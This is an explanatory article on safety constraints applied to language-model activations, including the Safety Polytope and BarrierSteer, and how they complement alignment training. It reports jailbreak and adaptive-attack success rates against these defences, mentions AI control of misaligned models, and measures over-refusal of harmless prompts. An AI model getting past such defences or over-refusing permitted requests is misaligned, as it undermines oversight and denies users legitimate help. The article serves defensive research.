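# Safety constraints on a language model's activations, used alongside alignment training

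## What are safety constraints on a model's activations, and what would they add to alignment training?

A safety constraint on a language model's activations is a rule about the numbers that the model computes internally while it writes an answer. A program reads those numbers partway through the computation and compares them with a region that represents safe behaviour. It changes the numbers or makes the model refuse only if they fall outside that region. The program doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how any input becomes an output. Alignment training does change the weights, so that the model behaves as its developers intend.

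In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) proposed a constraint of this kind, the Safety Polytope, and suggested that it can work together with alignment training, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, it runs the prompt and everything it has written so far through a stack of layers to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one and appends it to the text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers.

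*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's layers in a way that makes activation constraints easy to picture. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a small neural network, which works on each position separately. The running total, called the residual stream, is the original vector plus the output of every layer so far. A last step converts it into scores for the next token. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector may contain a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

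An activation, or hidden state, is the vector at a given layer for a given token. In Llama-2 7B, a Meta model used in many safety experiments, each activation has 4,096 numbers. Later layers build on the activations of earlier ones, so a change at layer 15 affects every later layer and, through them, the next token. An intervention can therefore alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

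### Concepts as directions

A person can't interpret a list of 4,096 numbers just by reading it, but we can still write rules about such lists because many concepts roughly correspond to directions in the space of activations. For example, in older models of single words, subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives about the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", which suggests that one direction represents gender. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation in a modern model as lying some distance along each of thousands of such directions at once. Some of these directions are relevant to safety. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a harmfulness direction. Shifting activations along it makes a model interpret harmless instructions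 as harmful.

Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis, and it is less certain than its popularity suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples to the strong version include models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for models of this type, but accepts that directions approximate some features well.

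A classifier's accuracy also depends on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model that had learned the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to the model's activations were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling "my" pieces from "yours". "Harmful" is a much less clearly defined concept than who owns a piece.

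Finding a concept in the activations and changing it there are also separate abilities, and a constraint needs both. Lee and colleagues point out that the proof that the two are linked covers only a model's last layer. In the studies of sentiment and toxicity they review, steering worked best in the middle layers, where the evidence for this link is empirical.

### What alignment training does

A pretrained model predicts text, and will continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Developers usually first train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(R(A)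 − R(B)), where R is the score and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The language model then answers prompts, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to raise the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a reward model or reinforcement learning. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that DPO uses a mathematical identity by which the optimal model's probabilities, relative to the starting model's, encode the reward. DPO can therefore adjust the weights directly on pairs of better and worse answers, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

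A single score has trouble representing two conflicting aims. For the question "How to become a serial killer", a more complete answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, so an annotator who must pick one winner has to decide which aim matters more. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), who give this example in *Safe RLHF*, therefore asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately. They trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model C on the harm rankings and safe-or-unsafe labels across 14 categories. C scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero. Separating the questions also raised agreement among annotators from 61.65% on the combined judgement to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, though two-thirds agreement is still a modest basis for defining harm.

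Training then maximises reward subject to a limit on harm. Dai and colleagues initially wanted C(y, x) ≤ 0 to hold for every prompt x and every answer y that the model might give. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that for all possible answers, so they limited the expected cost instead, requiring E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0, where d sets how tight the limit is. An adjustable weight λ enforces this limit. It rises when the average cost is over the limit, so that harm counts for more in the next update, and falls when the model is within the limit, so that helpfulness counts for more. Three rounds of this training, starting from the small open model Alpaca-7B, cut the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%.

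### A limit on the average is not a limit on each answer

A model can satisfy a constraint on its average cost and still give harmful answers. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model answers two prompts, one at a cost of −10 and the other at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies the constraint, although the second answer is harmful. The paper calls this "safety compensation", because an extremely safe answer offsets an unsafe one. The same problem appeared in the paper's training runs, which used a model whose average cost was already under the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer.

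They fix this by penalising only the positive part of the cost. In the two-prompt example, the penalty is then 0 for the first answer and 5 for the second, so extra caution on the first can't offset the penalty on the second. In the same experiment, this version did reduce the number of unsafe answers.

Other researchers have tightened the limit in different ways. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that a limit on expected cost gives no guarantee about the worst outcomes, which matter most for rare but severe harms. Their method compares the trained model's full distribution of costs with a reference model's, so that the trained model should do better in the worst cases as well as on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the finished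 model meets even the average limit. SafeDPO, a variant of DPO, applies a fixed penalty to every unsafe answer. Nguyen and colleagues note that an infinite penalty would forbid unsafe answers outright, but that very large penalties make training numerically unstable.

All of these methods improve the training objective, but none checks answers once the model is in use. The cost model is used only during training, so the weights alone produce each answer, often to a prompt unlike any in the training set. The cost model was also imperfect, correctly classifying 85.88% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the third round of Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues wrote that checks before and after generation are "also warranted".

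### Detecting, pushing and constraining

Engineers can add such a check after training, without changing the model's weights. A check on activations takes one of three forms.

A probe is a small classifier that reads an activation and estimates whether the answer is turning harmful. To train one, researchers run the model on answers already labeled safe or unsafe and collect the hidden states. They usually label every token of an unsafe answer "unsafe", including the harmless ones, as *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) does. A probe takes far less compute to run than a second language model that reads the finished text. But it only detects harm and doesn't supply a better answer, so when it flags one, the system can only block, refuse or call in another tool.

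The standard way to compute a steering vector is to take the mean activation over examples of wanted behaviour and subtract the mean over examples of unwanted behaviour. During generation, the system adds this vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activation h at every token, so that h becomes h + αv. It does this whether the request is harmful or harmless, and this can reduce fluency and accuracy (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, *GAPS*, 2026). Conditional steering partly solves this problem. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), the system checks the prompt once and, if the prompt meets a condition, applies the vector to every token that follows. Fereidouni and colleagues compared two conditional methods with unconditional steering on two small models. At the same level of toxicity, the conditional methods did less harm to the models' ability to predict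 ordinary text.

A constraint changes an activation only when the activation violates it, and only as much as necessary. Its designers define a safe region, and when an activation h falls outside it, the system searches for the nearest point h* that satisfies the constraint and replaces h with h*.

If a constraint limits an activation's position along a "harm" direction to at most 3, activations at 5 and 9 move to 3, and one at 2 stays where it is. A steering vector that subtracts 2 from each would move the activations at 2, 5 and 9 to 0, 3 and 7, which changes the first unnecessarily and leaves the last well above the limit. The Safety Polytope applies many such constraints at once, each with a flat boundary.

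Safe RLHF limits the average of a fairly direct estimate of harm. A constraint on activations applies to each answer, and to each token, while the model is running, but it uses a less direct estimate. It tests whether a vector lies inside a region learned from labelled examples, as the cost model in Safe RLHF is. Tran and colleagues state that their method's guarantees hold only if the learned boundary captures the safety property that people had in mind.

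Tests of all these tools commonly use two measurements, attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal. ASR is the share of adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful answer. People write these prompts, or search programs optimise them, to get past a model's defences. Chen and colleagues measure ASR mainly on HarmBench, a standard benchmark that includes both kinds of prompt. ASR depends on which attacks the testers chose, so rates from different papers are hard to compare. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so testers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Tran and colleagues observed over-refusal in the fixed-direction steering methods they tested against their own.

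### What "complement" may mean

In their discussion of earlier work, Chen and colleagues write that methods such as Safe RLHF need retraining, give little insight into what the model has learned about safety, and leave no way to correct it after deployment. They intend the Safety Polytope to fill those gaps as "a complementary approach that can work alongside training-time methods". They compared it with other defences, such as protective prompts and simpler classifiers, on three existing models. They did not compare safety training alone, the constraint alone and the two together on the same model.

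Tran and colleagues also call methods of this type complementary, but their reason is that aligned models remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts, so another layer of protection is worth having. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *From Weights to Activations*. They describe training as reshaping the landscape that the model's computation travels through, and steering as deflecting its path. They consider how the two interact an open question, and say steering could conflict with what alignment training has put in place, or bypass it.

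Part of the difficulty is that "complementary" can stand for at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Using both safeguards may stop more attacks than using either alone. Testing this takes four measurements on the same attacks: the model with neither safeguard, with training only, with the constraint only, and with both. If the attack success rate is 50% with neither and 10% with either one alone, each removes 40 percentage points, but together they cannot remove 80. A fairer benchmark is to assume that the constraint stops the same proportion of otherwise successful attacks after training as before. In this example it stops four in five, which would leave a 2% success rate with both. A rate of 10% would mean that the second safeguard had added nothing.

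Alignment training and activation constraints may catch different failures. For example, training might deal well with plainly worded requests, and the constraint with odd strings of characters that no annotator saw. A benchmark of only plain requests would then not show the constraint's benefit. A single overall attack success rate can also hide the difference, so testers have to report results for each attack, or better, for each prompt.

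The constraint may be quicker to update than the model itself. When a new jailbreak appears, a developer who relies on training has to collect data, retrain the model and test it again. Ostermann and colleagues stress that an intervention on activations can be switched on, adjusted or removed immediately. Finding a good new boundary still takes labelled examples and some training, though of something much smaller than the model. The constraint could have this advantage even if it never beat a freshly trained model on any benchmark, so the evidence would come from comparing the hours and money each update takes.

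The constraint may still work when alignment training has failed. Chen and colleagues touch on this when they mention AI control, which is research into keeping a system safe even if its model is misaligned, meaning it has aims its developers did not intend. Training can also fail in more ordinary ways, because the safety training was poor or because someone later fine-tuned the model and weakened it. In any of these cases, the constraint would work only if harm still showed up in the part of the activations it monitors, which its designers found by studying one particular model at one particular time.

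## How is a safe region learned and enforced inside a trained model?

The Safety Polytope (SaP), which Chen and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, learns its safe region from examples. It fits a set of flat boundaries between a model's activations on safe and unsafe answers. When an activation crosses one of these boundaries during generation, SaP moves it back.

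### Why the region has flat sides

The idea comes from the constrained Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent that makes a series of choices under limits. At each step, the agent observes a state and picks an action, which earns a reward and may incur costs. The agent tries to maximize its total reward while keeping the expected total of each cost under a limit. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. Each kind of harm, such as fraud or misinformation, can have its own cost. The framework suits language because harm often builds up over a whole answer, even if no single token is harmful.

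An engineer using this framework for a robot can often write the costs down, for example as a penalty for coming too close to a wall. Nobody has a formula for misinformation, so SaP has to learn the costs from examples. This is much easier if each cost is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the state. Let f be the list of expected feature totals for an answer, and φ_k the list of weights for the kth kind of harm. The expected cost is then φ_k · f, and limiting it to ξ_k gives the rule φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k. The points that satisfy one rule lie on one side of a flat surface, so the points that satisfy several rules form a region with flat sides, called a polytope. Each side is called a facet.

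For its features, SaP uses the model's activation at the current token instead of expected totals over an answer. This activation already carries information about the prompt and the answer so far. Because of this substitution, the theory makes a polytope a reasonable shape to try but doesn't prove that harmful activations lie outside one. However, every activation has to meet the limit, which rules out the safety compensation that Safe RLHF's limit on average cost allows.

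### The encoder and the facets

SaP places its facets in the space of a new vector z, which a small trainable layer called the concept encoder computes from each activation h. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The raw activation mixes many concepts in the same 4,096 numbers, so a facet placed directly among the activations could easily respond to several unrelated things. Training pushes the encoder to set most entries of z to zero for any given activation, which makes each remaining entry more likely to represent one concept.

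Each facet has a direction φ_k and a threshold ξ_k. Its score for an encoded activation z is s_k = φ_k · z − ξ_k, and a positive score is a violation. An activation counts as safe only if it violates no facet. This lets a polytope use different facets for dissimilar harms, such as fraud and child abuse, which a single flat boundary would have to put on the same side.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a request for made-up content. The request triggers a facet associated with misinformation, SaP corrects the activation, and the model declines to write something without evidence. The researchers found this kind of specialisation when they analysed the facets after training, although the training labels distinguished only safe from unsafe.

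### How training places the facets

Training adjusts the encoder, directions and thresholds together to reduce a four-part loss, a number that measures how badly the current boundaries perform.

The first part applies to safe examples, for which each facet's score s_k should be at or below −m. The margin m keeps these examples away from the boundary. A facet that scores above −m adds a penalty of [s_k + m]₊, where the brackets mean that a negative value counts as zero.

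The second part applies to unsafe examples, which have to violate at least one facet by the same margin, m. If the highest facet score is below m, the penalty is the shortfall, [m − max s_k]₊.

Suppose z has two numbers, x and y, the two facets are x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, and m is 0.5. A safe example at (0.8, 0.2) has scores of −0.2 and −0.8. It is inside the region but too close to the first facet, so it gets a penalty of 0.3. An unsafe example at (1.2, 0.4) is outside the region by only 0.2, so it also gets a penalty of 0.3. Moving the facet would help one example and hurt the other, so to fix both, training has to change the encoder or tilt the facet so that the two examples end up further apart.

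The third part of the loss spreads the unsafe examples among the facets, because if one facet catches most of them early on, the others get little signal to learn from. Let p_k be the share of unsafe examples that facet k handles. The entropy of these shares, −Σ p_k log p_k, is zero when one facet handles everything and highest when all handle equal shares, so the loss rewards higher entropy. But real harms aren't equally common, so an even split doesn't ensure that each facet matches a recognisable kind of harm.

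The fourth part adds up the absolute values of the entries in z. This penalizes every non-zero entry, which keeps the encoder's output sparse.

### Moving an activation back inside

While the model writes, SaP encodes the activation at one chosen layer for each new token and computes the facet scores. If none is positive, it leaves the activation alone. Otherwise it looks for the nearest replacement h* that satisfies every facet:

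minimise ‖h − h*‖ subject to φ_k · z(h*) ≤ ξ_k for every k.

Without the encoder, the correction moves an activation to the nearest point that satisfies every facet. With the same facets as before, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, an activation at (1.6, 0.4) violates the first by 0.6 and satisfies the second. The nearest point that satisfies both is (1.0, 0.4), so the correction reduces x by 0.6 and leaves y unchanged. An activation at (1.6, 1.3) violates both facets and moves to (1.0, 1.0).

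The search has to handle all the facets together, because correcting one violation can cause another. If the second rule were y ≤ x instead, the point (1.6, 1.5) would satisfy it and violate only x ≤ 1. Reducing x to 1 would give (1.0, 1.5), which breaks the second rule. The nearest point that satisfies both rules is (1.0, 1.0).

The encoder makes it harder to find a safe replacement activation. SaP has to replace h, because the model's next layer takes h as input, but the facets are flat only in the space of z. With a linear encoder, they would be flat in the space of h too, and standard methods could find the nearest safe point exactly. A nonlinear encoder bends them. For example, suppose the encoder replaces negative values of x and y with zero, and one facet requires the encoded x minus the encoded y to be at most 0.5. The points (0.5, −1) and (1.5, 1) are then both safe, but the point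 halfway between them, (1, 0), is not. The safe region therefore has a dent, and an activation in the dent may have safe points on either side.

SaP uses gradient descent, repeatedly making the small change to the activation that most reduces a penalty combining constraint violations with distance from the original activation. The result depends on how heavily the penalty weights violations. Suppose x starts at 1.6 with a limit of 1, and the search minimises (x − 1.6)² + w[x − 1]₊. With w at 1.2 or more, the search ends at 1, but with w at 0.8 it settles at 1.2, which is still unsafe. The search can also run out of steps before it reaches the boundary. Tran and colleagues criticise SaP for its slow search, its linear boundaries, and the retraining that may be needed to add a constraint.

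The correction doesn't specify what the model writes, so if the model politely refuses, it must already have learned in training to refuse from an activation like that one. SaP may therefore rely on alignment training for its good answers, even though it works separately from that training.

### Results on three models

Chen and colleagues tested SaP against nine attack methods from HarmBench on Llama2-7B, Ministral-8B and the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B. They trained the facets on only the three strongest attacks so that they could use the other six to check whether the boundaries worked on attacks not used in training. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

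| Model | Attack success without SaP | Attack success with SaP | Successful attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 98% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 94% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 57% |

The last column gives the drop in attack success rate as a share of the original rate. By that measure, SaP was about equally effective on the two larger models, Llama2 and Ministral, although Ministral's original rate was four times Llama2's. It was much less effective on Qwen2. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed on any of the three models.

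The researchers also steered the models with an ordinary classifier trained on the same kind of activations. It told safe from unsafe about as accurately as SaP but defended the models less well. Chen and colleagues conclude that an explicit geometric model of safety matters. Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls, while a correction also depends on the boundary's orientation.

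The two-dimensional example shows how a rule can separate safe from unsafe activations but still correct the unsafe ones badly. Suppose that the safe examples lie around (0.4, 0.4) and the unsafe ones around (1.6, 0.4), so that only x is related to harm. A classifier with the rule x + 3y ≤ 2.3 separates them perfectly, but the nearest point to (1.6, 0.4) that satisfies the rule is (1.55, 0.25). Moving the activation there makes the classifier label it safe, but x has barely changed, so the model will probably still write the same harmful answer. The facet x ≤ 1 separates these examples equally well, but it moves the activation to (1.0, 0.4), halfway to the safe group. SaP's loss also rewards only separation, so it doesn't rule out badly angled facets, though the experiments suggest that the problem affects SaP less.

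Chen and colleagues acknowledge that steering sometimes made Ministral's answers incoherent. Attack success counts only harmful answers, so an incoherent answer counts as a successful defence, and some of Ministral's fall from 55.77% to 3.25% may come from broken text. MMLU would be unlikely to reveal this, because its questions are harmless and can be answered with a single letter. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that some facets stayed inactive despite the entropy term, so a polytope with 30 facets may contain fewer than 30 working rules, and that the method gives no formal guarantee, since the model may still write something harmful from an activation that satisfies every facet.

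Another group, Tran and colleagues, later reran SaP as a baseline for their own method and got weaker results. They trained it on 320 harmful behaviours, using all nine attack methods, and tested it on 80 unseen behaviours. Attack success fell from 51.19% to 23.91% on Ministral and from 23.89% to 5.35% on Qwen2. SaP did better on Qwen2 than in the original test, but on Llama2, where it had originally done best, attack success rose slightly, from 6.06% to 6.88%. No single cause explains the gap, because the two experiments used different training data and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline carefully when they are proposing a competing method. Still, SaP's benefit clearly depends a great deal on the set-up.

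The same researchers also tried an adaptive attack, which the attacker optimises against the defended model. SaP made almost no difference. The attack succeeded 70% of the time with SaP and 74% without it on Ministral, 76% and 72% on Llama2, and 63% and 62% on Qwen2.

MMLU scores again stayed within 0.3 points of the originals. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require worked answers, Qwen2's score fell by about half, from 24.94% to 12.63%, while the other models' scores barely changed. A stable MMLU score therefore doesn't prove that steering leaves a model's abilities intact. Two simpler steering methods caused nearly the same drop on Qwen2, so the polytope itself is probably not the cause.

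### The models already had some training

SaP's results don't show what it would do without alignment training, because the three models it was tested on had already had at least some. Tran and colleagues used all three in their experiments, and describe the models they used as instruction-tuned and safety-aligned. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests, and may or may not include examples of refusal.

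How much safety training each model received is less clear. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410* describes an instruction-tuned model but mentions no safety training. The high attack success rate on Ministral is consistent with little safety training but doesn't prove it. The example command in lasgroup's *Learning Safety Constraints for LLMs*, the code released with the SaP paper, loads the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.

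A full test of the combination needs four measurements. The SaP paper reports at most two of them for each model, the trained model with and without the constraint. No experiment in the paper varied the alignment training. A researcher could obtain the missing measurements by fitting SaP to the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the same model and attacking both in the same way.

Comparing the three models with each other is a poor substitute because they come from different companies and differ in size and training data as well as in safety training. The results also don't follow a simple pattern. SaP stopped the largest share of attacks on the model with the lowest initial attack success rate, but the smallest share on the model with the middle rate.

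The experiments support only the claim that, on models with some prior training, SaP can stop many of the attacks that the training missed, at least when the attackers don't adapt to it.

### How many facets does it need?

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (July 2026), Uehara, Imai and colleagues asked how many facets a polytope needs to describe the safe region, and whether those facets should be flat. In the original work, defence levelled off at around 20 to 30 facets and classification accuracy at around 30 to 40. Those facets covered all kinds of harm together. Uehara and colleagues instead trained a separate classifier for each of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled questions and answers.

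On Qwen2-1.5B, the best number of facets ranged from 5 to 25, depending on the category, when the facets started in random directions. Many of these facets duplicated others. For categories such as discrimination and violence, adding facets meant that each unsafe example violated more of them, but accuracy stayed flat.

They solved this by replacing SaP's concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder. It also produces a mostly zero vector, here with 16,384 entries, but it has a decoder trained to rebuild the original activation from that vector. SaP's encoder only has to be sparse and separate safe from unsafe, so it can discard everything else. The autoencoder has to keep enough information to rebuild the activation, so its features should follow the structure of the activations more closely.

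Uehara and colleagues then grouped the unsafe examples into clusters and gave each cluster one facet, facing towards the cluster's centre. On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, this produced two facets for 12 of the 14 categories and three for another, while the last category had no data. Accuracy ranged from 94.9% for misinformation to 99.0% for drugs and weapons. On Qwen2-1.5B, two facets were enough for 10 of the 14, though sometimes with lower accuracy. For child abuse, two facets were 83.3% accurate, whereas five facets initialised in random directions reached 93.1%.

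They see the result as suggestive evidence that a few directions can describe the boundary between safe and unsafe. But they arrived at two partly because they picked the number of clusters with the highest silhouette score, which measures whether examples are closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest one. The score needs at least two clusters, so two was effectively the lowest possible answer. It also doesn't directly measure how well the facets classify, only how neatly the examples cluster. They ran no sweep with random starting directions on the larger model, so the high accuracy there shows that two facets are usually enough for this dataset, but not that the autoencoder was necessary. Even at two per category, a system that covers all 14 categories needs about as many facets as the original polytope.

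### Would a cone fit better?

A flat facet classifies every activation beyond it as unsafe, however far to the side that activation lies. If harmful activations spread out from a point in roughly one direction, a cone would enclose them more tightly. Uehara and colleagues define each cone by a tip, an axis and an angle α, and classify an activation as unsafe if the direction from the tip to the activation is within α of the axis.

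In two dimensions, a cone might have its tip at (1, 0) and its axis along x. The activation at (1.6, 0.4) then lies about 34 degrees off the axis, measured from the tip. If the cone's angle is 45 degrees, the activation falls inside it and is marked unsafe, but at 30 degrees it falls outside. At 90 degrees the cone's surface is flat and the rule becomes x ≤ 1 again, so a flat facet is a special case of a cone.

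Cones were hard to train. If the axis starts in a poor direction, training widens the angle to catch more unsafe examples, but a wide cone gives little information about how to improve the axis, and many cones ended up flat. Training the axis first, then the angle, then both together prevented the worst failures. On the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy in the worst category was 53.5% with a simpler schedule, and every category reached at least 93% with the three stages.

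Cones had only a small benefit over flat facets. In the 12 categories where the instruction-tuned model had results for both shapes with the same type of autoencoder, cones were more accurate in five, less accurate in five and equal in two. A single classifier trained on all the categories together reached 95.6% with cones and 94.0% with flat facets. But the flat facets were at a disadvantage because their directions differed in length, while the cones' directions all had the same length. Cylinders, which also used equal lengths, reached 95.0% even though training had shrunk most of their radii to zero, leaving little more than pairs of flat boundaries. Much of the cones' advantage may therefore have come from the equal lengths rather than the shape.

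These tests measure classification on examples similar to the training data. Uehara and colleagues did not steer a model with the new constraints or test them against jailbreaks. They did run one small test of blocking, using flat facets on Qwen2-1.5B with 482 prompts. The model alone blocked 82.4% of harmful requests and allowed 96.5% of helpful ones. With the constraint added, it blocked 84.1% and allowed 89.3%. Blocking of harmful requests rose by 1.7 points, which is no more than about eight prompts, while the share of helpful requests allowed fell by 7.2 points. A classifier can do very well on a balanced dataset and still add little to a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

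### Does training change where harm shows up?

Uehara and colleagues also compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a comparison the SaP paper did not make for any model. They fitted two flat facets at each of several layers and measured how well these separated safe from unsafe.

In the instruction-tuned models, later layers tended to work better. On Qwen2-1.5B, average accuracy rose from 81.2% at layer 4 to 89.0% at layer 28, and the rank correlation between depth and accuracy was 0.93, where 1 would mean that each deeper layer did better than the one before. On the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.66, with a confidence interval that just included zero. The pretrained version showed no clear trend, with a correlation of −0.21. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning moves safety information towards the later layers. This is plausible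 but not established, because the comparison covers only one pair of models and the confidence intervals of the two correlations overlap widely.

The pretrained model's facets were between 92.8% and 95.6% accurate at every layer tested, and reached the top of that range as early as layer 4. The best layer of the instruction-tuned version reached 98.5%. So a model can represent the difference between harmful and harmless text before anyone trains it to refuse, and a constraint can detect harm without alignment training. These experiments don't address whether the constraint can also turn that detection into a good answer without alignment training. If instruction tuning does move this information to different layers, a developer who retrains a model may also need to choose a new layer and fit the facets again.

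## Are there faster or simpler constraints than a polytope?

SaP is slow because it searches for a safe activation every time it corrects a token. Three other methods replace the search with a formula. BarrierSteer learns curved boundaries around harmful activations, and activation capping limits the activation along one direction. AlphaSteer pushes activations towards refusal while leaving those of harmless requests almost unchanged.

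### Curved barriers

In control engineering, a barrier function b is zero or positive inside a machine's safe region and negative outside it, and a controller uses the function to compute corrections. Tran and colleagues applied this idea to activations in BarrierSteer, released in February 2026. SaP's facet x ≤ 1 corresponds to the barrier b = 1 − x, but BarrierSteer's barriers are small neural networks, so their boundaries can curve.

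Each model gets four barriers. On Qwen2-1.5B they have 23.6 million parameters in total, slightly fewer than SaP's 25.7 million, so size doesn't explain any advantage over SaP. The training loss resembles the first two parts of SaP's. Every token counts as an example, so answers to 320 harmful behaviours under nine attacks gave about 2.75 million labelled activations per model. Collecting them took 15 to 60 minutes, and training the barriers took ten minutes at most.

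### One correction, step by step

BarrierSteer treats the activation at layer 20 as a position, and the change since the previous token as a velocity, u₀ = h_t − h_{t−1}. If every barrier is zero or more, it does nothing. Otherwise it looks for the velocity u closest to u₀ that meets the control barrier condition:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇b_k(h_t) · u + α b_k(h_t) ≥ 0 for every k.

The gradient ∇b_k points in the direction in which barrier k rises fastest, so ∇b_k · u is the rate at which the barrier's value changes. When b_k is negative, the condition requires it to rise at a rate of at least α times the violation, where α is a strength the developer chooses. The corrected activation is h_{t−1} + u. Minimizing a squared distance under linear conditions is a quadratic program.

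If the barrier is 1 − x, the strength is 1, the previous activation is (0.6, 0.4) and the current one is (1.6, 0.4), then the velocity u₀ is (1, 0). The barrier's value is −0.6 and its gradient is (−1, 0), so the condition becomes −u_x − 0.6 ≥ 0, which means u_x can be at most −0.6. The closest velocity to (1, 0) that satisfies this is (−0.6, 0), and the corrected activation is (0.6, 0.4) + (−0.6, 0) = (0, 0.4).

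SaP's rule would have moved the same activation only to (1.0, 0.4), the nearest safe point. BarrierSteer moves it further because it starts from the previous activation, cancels all movement towards the boundary, and then adds a push away from it. Tran and colleagues mostly use much lower strengths, and at a strength of 0.1 the same step would end at (0.54, 0.4).

With a single barrier B, the quadratic program has an exact solution that needs no solver. Let c be the amount by which u₀ misses the condition, c = −(∇B · u₀ + αB). If c is positive, then

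u = u₀ + (c / ‖∇B‖²) ∇B.

In the example c is 1.6, which gives (1, 0) + 1.6 × (−1, 0) = (−0.6, 0) again.

### Merging several barriers into one

To use this formula with several barriers, BarrierSteer first merges them:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κ b_k(h)).

The merged value B is never higher than the lowest individual barrier, so if B is zero or more, every barrier is satisfied. A larger κ makes B follow the lowest barrier more closely. For two barriers at −0.6 and 0.6, B is −0.60 when κ is 100 and −0.86 when κ is 1. Merging also keeps corrections fast as barriers are added. In one timing test, increasing the number of barriers from 4 to 60 raised the time per corrected token from 25 to 275 milliseconds with the full quadratic program, but only from 1.3 to 8.8 milliseconds with the merged barrier.

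A developer could therefore train a barrier for a new kind of harm and add it to the existing ones. Tran and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B with 14 barriers, each trained separately on one category of harm. The model gave harmful answers to 22.77% of the test prompts without steering, 4.74% on average with a single barrier, and 0.86% with all 14 merged.

The last figure needs some caution because it comes from a κ of 0.01. At that setting, merging 14 barriers of equal value gives a result about 264 lower than each of them (ln 14 divided by 0.01), which can make the corrections very large. With κ at 50, the merged barrier stays close to the lowest one, and the harmful rate was 7.59%, worse than with a single barrier. The full quadratic program has no such offset and reached 1.82%, which is better evidence that separately trained barriers work together. However, all these runs used a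 strength of 1, and the researchers measured only harmful answers. In their main experiment, the same model refused 77% of harmless prompts at that strength.

### What BarrierSteer achieved

The main experiment tested four safety-trained models on 80 harmful behaviours that were not used to train the barriers. In each cell below, the first figure is without BarrierSteer and the second is with it. Over-refusal is the share of XSTest prompts that a model refuses. These prompts are harmless but sound dangerous, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process.

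| Model | Attack success | Adaptive attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50% → 0.00% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19% → 0.83% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.06% → 1.28% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89% → 0.66% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

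BarrierSteer stopped nearly all of the nine standard attacks. It also helped against attacks optimised against the defended model, where SaP had made almost no difference. More than half of these optimised attacks still succeeded on Gemma, however. The main drawback was that Qwen2's mathematics score fell by about half, as it had with SaP.

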